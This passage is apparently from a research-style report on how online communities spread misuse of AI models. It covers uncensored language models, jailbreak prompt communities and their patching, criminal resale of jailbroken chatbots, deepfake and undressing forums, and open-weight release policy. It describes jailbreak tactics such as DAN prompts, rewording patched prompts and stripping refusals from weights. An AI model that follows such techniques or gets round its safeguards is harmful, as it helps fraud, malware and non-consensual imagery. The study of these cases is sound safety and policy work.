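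He also found that the five most popular accounts received 60.6% of downloads. His abstract gives a similar figure for the top 5% of accounts, but that must be a slip, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is about 65, and the top 20 alone received 85.8%.

In his data, nearly half of the repositories were labelled as quantised, but these received only 10.1% of the downloads, which seems to challenge the importance that 10a Labs gives to compressed copies. However, the labels are unreliable. The largest redistributor in both studies, which mainly publishes compressed copies, received 21.5% of all the downloads by itself. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many quantised models lacked a clear label.

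### How often the models comply

Two studies tested whether uncensored models answer harmful requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. He used GPT-5 to classify whether each answer complied at least partly, and its classifications matched his own in 99.7% of a sample of 300. Lin and colleagues gave 55 prompts to 84 uncensored models and 22 others, and counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 typical phrases of refusal.

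Their figures differ partly because they scored answers differently. Lin's group would count a nonsensical answer as compliance if it contained none of those phrases, while Sokhansanj would count it as a failure. The requests also differed. Some of Sokhansanj's tested compliance with Chinese rules. One of these asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which few people outside China would call harmful. 10a Labs gives his result as 74.1%, a figure from an earlier version of his paper.

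Neither percentage is an average for all the uncensored models on Hugging Face, because Sokhansanj chose one model from each family, favouring large and recent ones, and Lin's group sampled equal numbers of models made by each method. But both found that uncensored models answered at least three times as many harmful requests as ordinary ones. Ordinary models still answered about a fifth of the requests, even though nearly all of Sokhansanj's were asked without a jailbreak.

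Sokhansanj found no consistent link between a model's size and how readily it complied with requests. Some models with 14 billion weights, small enough for a good home computer, scored as high as much larger ones. The tests measured compliance rather than the quality of the answers, and a small model may comply with a request but get the answer wrong.

### Evidence of criminal use

Sokhansanj did not try to measure criminal use. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed all the others as "ambiguous". It had no category for harmless applications, so even an uncensored program for summarising documents would count as ambiguous.

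Lin and colleagues found a much smaller share. Two security professionals reviewed the GitHub projects the team had collected and identified 229 that used uncensored models. Only 14 of these, or 6%, were malicious, and all 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler. Most of the rest were benign chatbots and other benign programs for people to run at home.

The two percentages measure different things. 10a Labs searched for types of application as well as model names, which would turn up more hacking tools. It also covered a later period and used an AI model for the sorting. Lin's group counted erotic role-play as a cybercriminal activity, although adults can lawfully write erotic fiction in many countries. None of their 229 would have counted under a definition limited to hacking and fraud.

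They also identified 52 commercial websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had reportedly hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse. It had started to remove them, but some users reworded theirs to get past the rules.

The models' makers advertised similar purposes. They mentioned adult role-play in the tags or descriptions of about 30% of the models that Lin's group found, and offensive cybersecurity in fewer than 4%. This suggests that Hartford was right about what many people wanted, though someone planning a fraud has no reason to announce it and can use a general model.

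There is some direct evidence, which NPR calls anecdotal, that criminals and extremists are interested in uncensored models. WYSU reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the automated tool. Neither case shows that the models' answers were accurate or that anyone used the models to commit a crime.

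Lin's group searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty of them promoted applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. In the other 12, experienced users shared instructions, scripts and recommendations with people willing to build a cheaper alternative themselves.

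## Communities that share jailbreak prompts, 2022–2026

Jailbreak prompts can stop working at any time, whereas an uncensored model works for as long as someone has a copy. Most people write the prompts for hosted models such as ChatGPT, which the company that runs them can change. People have traded these prompts in public since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so the company can also read the posts and fix its model.

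### The first jailbreakers

In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, users posted screenshots of it breaking its own rules, mostly on Twitter and Reddit. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who did this in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers approached the most active posters first and asked them to suggest others. Some interviewees worked for Microsoft or Google, and one handled inventory at a cannabis farm. One described the active group as "at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who swapped ideas in group chats and adapted each other's prompts.

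Jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, so the people who wrote them did not need to know how to program. Inie and colleagues cite a separate experiment with 92 participants in which people with no training in computing or language models also jailbroke the models.

Most of the interviewees did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his models under control, and that their safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Others wanted a job in the field or enjoyed the attention, and one had written a post about ChatGPT that roughly 100,000 people saw.

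Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, partly because they define it as "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They studied people who shared their results openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to tell them about a crime. The public scene was small enough at first that the 28 people interviewed made up a fair part of it, so the interviews are good evidence of what motivated the pioneers, though poor evidence about the much larger communities that came later.

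### Prompts in the wild, 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how widely people were sharing jailbreak prompts. The study collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in two public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks, identified mainly by the labels users had given them. The six Discord servers it covered were listed in a public directory, so it would have missed prompts shared only in private groups.

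The paper takes its title from DAN, short for "do anything now", the best-known family of early jailbreaks. The first example in the data appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later, and people kept posting new ones until October.

The paper reports 131 "jailbreak communities", but these are groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers compared every pair of prompts by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used software to find clusters among the links. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small clusters over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days in the larger clusters.

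Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and modified the prompts that worked, and that the others soon disappeared. This is plausible, but the figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, and any one version may have stopped working sooner.

A small group of users did much of the refining of jailbreak prompts, but most of the prompts came from other people. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine prompts each. The most productive account shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Together, the 28 accounts shared about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total. If each of the 632 one-time contributors shared a single prompt, they supplied about 45%.

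### What a patch achieved

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues selected 55 from the 11 largest clusters and combined each with 390 questions that OpenAI's models should not answer under the company's rules. They asked each question five times. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt. With a jailbreak prompt, it answered 68.5% on average, and 99.8% with the most effective one.

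The 41% is high partly because the rules covered legal, financial and health advice and political lobbying, as well as malware and violence. Some jailbreaks made the model refuse harmless requests. But five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to find it.

OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, and 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time on it. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard without announcing it. The change took effect without the users of those prompts having to install anything or agree to it.

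However, the patch was incomplete. When the researchers reworded the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. A patch like this stopped people who copied an old prompt from a website, but not people willing to rework it, as the 28 persistent accounts had been doing all year.

These results are dated because newer models have replaced the ones studied, and companies have since added more protections, such as separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen. The study is still useful as a record of how people responded when a company could fix the system they were attacking.

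### From Reddit and Discord to prompt sites

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data. From September, websites for sharing prompts supplied more than 75%. Some of these sites let users package a prompt with a model, so visitors could start chatting without copying the prompt.

Not every site lasted. JailbreakChat, where visitors voted on which prompts worked, stopped updating after May 2023.

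Some users preferred secrecy. Prompts in one cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and members explicitly asked one another not to post them publicly, in case they were detected. People who share uncensored models have less reason for secrecy, since publicity leads to more copies of a model and makes it harder to remove. Publicity also attracts users to a jailbreak, but it may lead developers to patch it sooner.

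The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. By the time Reddit banned it in December 2025, it had more than 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Much of this growth probably reflects ChatGPT's own. Even so, the subreddit had become far bigger than the circle Inie and colleagues interviewed. Meanwhile, X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking a punishable offence.

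Some members of these communities have asked for help with abuse. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* described a Reddit thread in which someone posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another user did. Reddit removed the request and the picture after WIRED pointed them out. Mwende (2025) summarised the report in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, writing that the thread had become a hub for trading prompts and techniques.

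Reddit banned the subreddit under its rule against breaking the site, although a spokesperson told WIRED that Reddit also prohibits non-consensual intimate media. Like the closure of r/deepfakes, the ban removed a place where newcomers could easily find help. It did not change how any model responded to the prompts, which only Google and OpenAI could do. It is unknown how many members moved elsewhere.

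### Reselling access to hosted models

Some people sold jailbroken models to criminals. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 in July and August. Prices ranged from a few dollars to $199 a month.

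The researchers obtained nine of the services, buying seven and getting two for free. Three other sellers, including WormGPT's, took payment but never gave them access. WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in less than two months, but other buyers also complained that they had got nothing, so some of this money may have come from scamming buyers.

Few of the nine services seem to have involved building a model. Three relied on jailbreak prompts, and several sent customers' requests to OpenAI's models. Some of those were older models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored because they answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Another service appeared to run on a hobbyist's uncensored version of Llama 2. Customers paid more for convenience, and perhaps for a threatening name, than for a new capability.

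By March 2024, only four of the nine criminal services still worked. Two had stopped because their websites had gone offline, and three because OpenAI had retired the old models they used. OpenAI could end several services in a day this way, apparently just by clearing out obsolete products. The four that still worked were the one based on Llama 2 and all three that relied on jailbreak prompts, even though a company can repair its model to block such prompts.

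On Quora's Poe and a public prompt-sharing site, Lin and colleagues also found 198 free chatbots that could produce malicious material. Most used hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The makers of 143 of these chatbots had left their jailbreak prompts visible, so any visitor could have copied them. There were 127 different prompts, so some chatbots must have used the same one.

The researchers counted a chatbot if it produced usable malicious output in at least one of three tries at the same request, so some of the makers may have been hobbyists who just wanted a chatbot without limits. The counted chatbots on the prompt-sharing site averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. The researchers reported their findings to both platforms in autumn 2023. The platforms could have removed the chatbots at any time, but 150 of the 198 were still available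 in March 2024.

### From free testing to paid contests

Public jailbreaks also helped the companies test their models. In early 2023 companies urgently needed testers, and professional testing teams barely existed. Inie and colleagues report that developers used the jailbreak collections that a few enthusiasts kept on Twitter and in online repositories. One professional tester told them that his or her team had started over and done what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for six months.

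Public jailbreak posts gave companies free testing, but anyone who read a post could use the jailbreak until the company fixed it. A bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw, gives the finder a reason to tell the company first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, mentions bounty programmes as a way to identify attacks spreading on the internet and defend against them.

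Contests draw on the same enthusiasm as jailbreak communities. The security company Gray Swan has held 19 public competitions to break AI models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, these competitions supply the attacks it uses to test new releases, and its records now include 8.5 million conversations. Participants can still enjoy the challenge and win recognition, but their results go to professional testers.

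Testers increasingly treat jailbreaks like other security flaws. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a severity rating modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities. It would consider how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). Ease of use matters most for shared prompts, because a prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot spreads further than an attack that takes an expert all day. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that checks whether models' refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques and whether the models still answer harmless requests.

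### Whether hosted models have become harder to jailbreak

The best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its experts needed ten minutes to break the older system and more than seven hours to break the newer one. The requests concerned biological misuse, including weapons, which companies defend against most heavily.

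The institute's experts broke the first system by exploiting a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new attack for the second. For people who depend on shared prompts, this difference matters more than the 40-fold increase. Copying a working jailbreak takes almost no skill, but the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to invent one.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend across the industry, and the institute found progress to be very uneven. Some recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and most were easier to break on subjects other than biology. Resistance seemed to depend on how much work a company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then.

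Tests from 2026 show a similar spread. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four hosted models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each less than $300. Someone refused by one company's model can try another's, so a fix by the most careful company protects the public only to the extent that its model can do things the others can't.

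Even a low failure rate leaves room for persistence. Gray Swan found in November 2026 that a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

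If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 50% after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. But a model that has resisted one attack may also resist similar ones, and Gray Swan's attacks come from skilled competitors. The model's owner can also close the account of someone who keeps trying.

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it from every user. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could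 find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but it suspected that no model could yet be made perfectly resistant.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both back by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the filter would block other techniques. Still, Anthropic took less than three weeks to withdraw a model from all its users and restore it with the reported weakness largely fixed.

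## How the cases compare

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran the model on its own computers. In most of the other cases, hobbyists or website operators already had copies of the software they needed. Anyone who wanted to stop them had to go through an intermediary, such as a forum, a model hub or a payment company. The table compares all eight cases. An "easy tool" is one that people could use without programming. The times run from the release in the second column.

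| Case | What was released | What the community added | Time to an easy tool | Main channel | Main intervention | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/deepfakes | Face-swapping code, December 2017 | FakeApp, face collections, troubleshooting | About a month | Reddit | Reddit's ban, February 2018 | New forum within eight days; effect on video-making unknown |
| MrDeepFakes | DeepFaceLab, 2018, and academic code | Guides, face collections, custom videos for sale | Difficult scenes still took an expert in 2023 | The site's own forum | A service provider's withdrawal, May 2025 | More deepfake posts on three other sites; number of users who moved unknown |
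| Undressing apps | DeepNude, June 2019 | Copies, then bots and paid websites | Easy from the start | Websites | The maker's withdrawal, June 2019 | 181 sites by March 2026; share using hobbyists' models unknown |
| Civitai | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Tens of thousands of adapters of real people | Three months to a public hub; first easy program unknown | Civitai | Ban on models of real people, May 2025 | At least 50,000 models gone from the site; effect on image-making unknown |
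| After Civitai's ban | Copies of the deleted models | A searchable archive, guides, new adapters | Under two months | Hugging Face and 4chan | Hugging Face's removal of some reported models | Uploaders kept their accounts; number of downloads unknown |
| Child abuse material | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Offenders' altered models, some of known victims | Unknown; first recorded cases after nine months | Mostly unknown | UK offence covering models, April 2026 | Not in force by late August 2026 |
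| Uncensored language models | LLaMA's weights, March 2023 | Laptop software, compressed copies, removal of refusals | Days to run on a laptop; over two years to automate removing refusals | Hugging Face | Meta's takedown requests, 2023 | Thousands of uncensored models; extent of criminal use unknown |
| Jailbreak prompts | ChatGPT, November 2022, without its weights | Prompts to copy and paste | Weeks | Reddit and Discord, later prompt sites | OpenAI's update, November 2023 | Most tested prompts failed; rewording revived the best ones |

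Hobbyists packaged face-swapping as a Windows program in about a month but took more than two years to automate the removal of refusals from language models, so they did not get steadily faster at making tools easy to use.

Eight cases can't show how often a public release leads to abuse. They are well documented because people misused the tools, and there is no matching list of releases that people didn't misuse. The cases also overlap, since MrDeepFakes took over from r/deepfakes and at least three of the others involve Stable Diffusion. A pattern that appears in all the image cases may come from a single chain of events.

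### From thousands of pictures to one

Moderators at MrDeepFakes recommended using thousands of pictures of a person's face, and many adapters on Civitai needed about twenty. By early 2026, users could make a short video from a single photograph and a written description. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 41 days of posts on the 4chan board for sexual requests that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had also studied, and identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos with software. Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds.

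This puts people with few pictures online at greater risk. Cui and colleagues classed 55.8% of the items as showing non-celebrities, and compared this with 4.7% in earlier studies. The real change is probably smaller. Of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues examined on MrDeepFakes, 300 (15%) were little known or had no online presence. That site's rules excluded private individuals, while the 4chan board has no such rule. Cui and colleagues also counted every sexual image that their software judged to be AI-generated, some of which could show invented people.

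DeepNude doesn't fit the trend because it already needed only one photograph in 2019, but by 2026 people could do much more with one photograph. Some other requirements went up. Cui and colleagues put the graphics memory needed at 8 GB for a popular image model and 24 GB for a video model, which is more than many home users have. Jailbreaking the best-defended language models has also become harder.

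### How much a few people did

A small minority of members uploaded nearly all the videos on MrDeepFakes, and three redistributors made about half of the copies of uncensored models that 10a Labs counted. On the 4chan board, Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five items. Together these users posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and one of them posted 780. Most posts on the board are anonymous, so nobody can tell whether a few people also posted most of the rest.

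Original work was often more widely spread. Many contributors published just one uncensored model, celebrity adapter or jailbreak.

Activity was concentrated among a few people or accounts for different reasons in each case. Good face-swapped videos took skill, so few people made them. Repackaging a language model is easy to automate, so a few accounts could do it thousands of times, but redistributors are also easier to replace than experienced video-makers.

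Cui and colleagues argue that the prolific posters on 4chan also created demand. These posters had started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most productive of them opened a new one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who want a picture will ask where someone is answering, and might otherwise have asked in another thread. But the posters clearly influenced what people asked for. Some accepted only pictures of private individuals, and some wanted to know the woman's name and her relationship to the person asking.

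### Teaching, packaging and invention

Hobbyists rarely invented the methods behind these tools. FakeApp and llama.cpp made earlier research easier to use, and forum members taught newcomers. Of the 61 prolific posters on 4chan, 17 gave practical advice on hardware, prompts or training adapters.

Medeiros and colleagues counted only 0.4% of image requests as fulfilled, which would give people a reason to learn to make the images themselves. Cui and colleagues searched the rest of the thread for the same face and found a match for 22.6% of 16,876 requests. The two studies covered different boards and periods, but Cui and colleagues' method would also catch images not posted as direct replies. Many requesters may therefore have had less need to learn than the 0.4% figure suggests.

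Packaging a method as a simple program seems to matter most when the method already works but is awkward to use. The program that automated the removal of refusals depended on researchers first finding a way to remove them without retraining the model. Jailbreaks need no such packaging, since anyone can paste a prompt, but somebody had to write new ones when OpenAI blocked the old ones. Grok's users needed neither instruction nor a hobbyist's program.

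### Shared and separate channels

People used GitHub, YouTube, Google Colab and Hugging Face for both ordinary and abusive work, often with the same files. Cui and colleagues found that a guide on the 4chan board was a general tutorial for Wan, an open-weight video model. Much of it explained how to cut the time to make a clip on home hardware from 50 minutes to five. Removing such a guide from the internet would also take it away from people making harmless videos.

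The exceptions are places built for abuse, such as MrDeepFakes, most undressing sites and the offenders' forum that the Internet Watch Foundation investigated. Closing them does little harm to legitimate users, but the people who run them have less reason to cooperate than a company like Google, which has a reputation to protect.

### What would have happened anyway

Academic researchers wrote much of the code that members of MrDeepFakes discussed, and companies trained the models that hobbyists altered. Cheaper hardware probably explains less than one might expect, because people often did without it by using alternatives such as Colab and quantisation.

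Cui and colleagues' data can be used to roughly separate the hobbyists' contribution from that of better base models. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each item. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, accounted for 36.4% of the fully AI-generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. Hobbyists had published SDXL adapters for many celebrities, which may explain the difference. The choice of model depended much less on the subject in videos, where Wan accounted for 61.0% of those of celebrities and 70.7% of the others. This may be because an adapter for a particular person is less useful when the base model can animate any photograph.

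The detector can be wrong, and Cui and colleagues left out edited photographs because the detector handled them badly. Hobbyists also still had to adapt Wan. Its developers said they had filtered inappropriate material out of the training data, but people could fine-tune the model to produce sexual videos.

New uncensored language models suddenly became more common after the automated program appeared, which is the best evidence for these models that a hobbyist changed the pace. The best counterevidence is Grok, a company's own product. Overall, communities seem to have used capabilities that others had developed to make abuse possible sooner and for more people, though how much sooner is unknown.

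### User innovation and the people it harms

Eric von Hippel, a professor at MIT, studies users who develop or improve products for themselves. *The User Innovation Revolution*, Mangelsdorf's interview with him, describes "lead users" as the sophisticated users most likely to do this. *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks* (von Hippel, 2002) argues that users can develop, produce and distribute innovations among themselves, as they do with open-source software. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) sets out three conditions for communities that share information: some people must know something that is not widely known, some must be willing to give it away, and others must have a use for it.

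All three conditions held on r/deepfakes, on MrDeepFakes and among the developers of llama.cpp. Eric Hartford is a good example of a lead user, since he wanted a chatbot that would do as he asked and made one. The theory also helps explain why so many people contributed once and stopped, because people who innovate for their own use have less reason to continue after they have what they need. In scientific instruments, too, few users who developed one major innovation developed a second.

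Von Hippel's theory fits less well where hobbyists relied on companies. They could work independently only after a company had paid to train a model and its weights had become public. Most operators of undressing sites are also ordinary sellers who make a product for customers. His conditions also leave out the risk that companies such as OpenAI and Google could read what hobbyists gave away, which led people to keep some of their sharing private.

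A more serious problem is that user innovation usually benefits the people involved. Someone who improves a windsurfing board and shares the design helps other windsurfers. Deepfakes harm the women depicted in them, who neither make nor use the software. A community like MrDeepFakes can therefore hurt more people when it shares its knowledge more freely.

### What happened when companies dropped Kiwi Farms

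The best measurements of what happens when companies try to close a forum come from Kiwi Farms, a site known for organised harassment. In August 2022, a Canadian trans activist whom its members had harassed began campaigning for technology companies to drop it. On 3 September, Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum against attacks meant to overload it, and several other companies then dropped it too. The forum went completely offline for about a week that month and again in October, then came back.

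In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) compared the forum's activity before and after it went down. Posting fell by about half and stayed at that level until the end of 2022. While the forum was down, many members used its Telegram channels, but they soon returned when it reopened. Activity on its main rival did not change significantly. The displacement was therefore brief and mostly within the same community. The publicity also increased searches for the forum sevenfold for a few days, and 1,488 new people joined in.

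Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual users and half of the core members left. The 87% figure is misleading because they calculated it from everyone who had posted since 2013, including people who must have stopped years earlier. Elsewhere they put the fall in active users at 30% or about half. Activity later recovered, at one point to its former level, before the forum moved mainly to the dark web in 2023.

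"No Easy Way Out", a study of Kiwi Farms, concludes that cutting off a forum's suppliers is unlikely to be very effective unless someone also stops the people who maintain it. The operator of Kiwi Farms changed suppliers, built his own protection and told members where to find the site. MrDeepFakes also lost a supplier, but its operators announced that they would not return, and that choice may have mattered more than the supplier's decision.

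Kiwi Farms is an imperfect comparison for deepfake forums because harassers need a place to coordinate, whereas someone who has learned to make deepfakes can continue alone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point to another parallel, two 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks, but within months advertising and visits had risen on sites outside American jurisdiction.

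### Which interventions lasted

Interventions worked best when they took away something people kept needing. Jailbreaks and training on Colab required access to a company's computers, and Civitai relied on card payments.

Removing files did less to stop committed users, who need to download a file only once. DeepNude's maker, GitHub and Civitai all withdrew files that others had already copied. On the 4chan board, 98.7% of the sexual models that people linked to were on a single archive site for models that other hubs had removed. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models shared through the archive had disappeared from their original hub at least once. They collected only links that still worked, so this figure doesn't show what share of all deleted models survive.

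Closing a forum mainly affects beginners, who need repeated help. The closure of MrDeepFakes removed both the teachers and their guides. It may therefore have hindered newcomers more than the rise in posts elsewhere suggests, though nobody has measured this.

App stores are another place to intervene. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 undressing apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The stores can stop offering an app to new customers, but an undressing service can also run as a website, which doesn't need a store's approval.

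### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, the main US federal law on NCII, applies to both the people who publish it and the platforms that host it. President Trump signed the act in May 2025. It made publishing such images, including AI-generated ones, a crime, but gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for requesting removal. A platform must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation.

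The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces the rules for platforms. The FTC (2026) explained in a letter of 20 May that the rules cover services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for users' content, as well as services that regularly publish or host NCII. Its chairman had written to remind 15 large companies of their duties. They included Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but not the companies behind Civitai, Hugging Face or 4chan.

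The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer undressing tools because they seemed to have no process for people to request the removal of images. It did not object to the tools themselves. A company could apparently satisfy this part of the Act by adding such a process while continuing to sell fake nudes. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and was still encouraging people to use it in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026).

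Prosecutors have used the criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act. The first person convicted under it, a man from Ohio, had used more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone and made over 700 illegal images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He received 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing a deepfake alone. The Department of Justice credited the Act with helping it seize domains in June 2026, although the related arrest in Nice was on French charges after a parallel French investigation.

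It is too early to judge how well the rules for platforms work. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of takedowns on the three sites they studied, but their data end in September 2025, eight months before the deadline. The criminal ban had not stopped people from posting by early 2026, when Cui and colleagues found more than 24,000 items in 41 days. Medeiros and colleagues describe a 4chan user asking in October 2025 whether the new law had led to arrests. Another user replied that it had not and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day.

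The Act does not address making and keeping an image, asking someone else to make one, teaching the method, or supplying a model or adapter. Most of what hobbyist communities contributed therefore falls outside it. A hub may have to remove a sexual sample image of a real person, but the Act gives that person no clear way to demand that the hub also remove the model that made it.

Minnesota has tried to ban the tools, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns undressing apps and Grok's use for similar purposes but thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

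## What the cases imply for releasing model weights

The Take It Down Act applies once someone has published an image, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model's weights before anyone knows what people will do with them. The decision matters most for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and none of the eight cases is mainly about such models.

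The cases suggest an argument for caution. A developer can't take weights back once they are released, someone will remove the safeguards, and someone else will make the result easy to use. A dangerous ability would eventually reach people who could never have developed it themselves.

The cases strongly support the claim about recall. DeepNude's maker, Meta and Civitai all tried to withdraw files, and copies stayed in circulation each time. The claim about safeguards also holds for filters and refusals, which hobbyists have removed again and again. Sometimes there is little to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, and their safeguards barely got in the way, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

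The claim about ease of use is weaker, since hobbyists took more than two years to automate the removal of refusals and may have ignored many other capabilities. Even if all three claims are true, they are only about access, and how much harm wider access causes depends on what people could already do without the model.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge how much open models add to a threat. The assessor first establishes how serious the threat is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models make it worse, consider how hard the extra harm would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties. When they reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little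 evidence to say how much open models added.

The US government took a similar approach that July. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a study President Biden had ordered the year before. The NTIA found that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. That advice is more than two years old, and the models have changed a lot since then.

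The case for releasing weights is strong for most models. People can run an open model without sending private data to a company, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI lists these benefits and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. Open models also give customers an often cheaper alternative to a few large companies.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had served software well, but thought the risks of open-sourcing some highly capable models, which developers might soon build, could outweigh the benefits. Developers could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways, for example by giving outside researchers special access or releasing a model in stages. Open-source software also gets safer when someone finds a bug and users install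 the fix, but a person misusing a model has no reason to install a fix.

Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added harm, while Seger and colleagues were worried about models that did not exist yet, for which there could be no such evidence. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a developer can reverse the decision, but a developer cannot recall released weights, so the evidence may come too late.

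### Applying it to custom models of real people

There is enough evidence about Civitai's adapters for generating images of real people to try the method on them. The threat of someone making sexual images of a person from ordinary photographs existed before Stable Diffusion. But a good face swap took many pictures and a lot of skill, which protected most people better than the law did.

Adapters removed much of that protection, and people could not have used the big hosted generators instead, because those refused such requests. Nobody counted the images people made with adapters, so the added harm has not been measured, but the millions of downloads suggest that it was large. It was also hard to defend against, since models remained available after Civitai's ban.

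A similar model released today, by contrast, would add little to the misuse, because undressing sites are cheap and many people already have capable image models on their computers.

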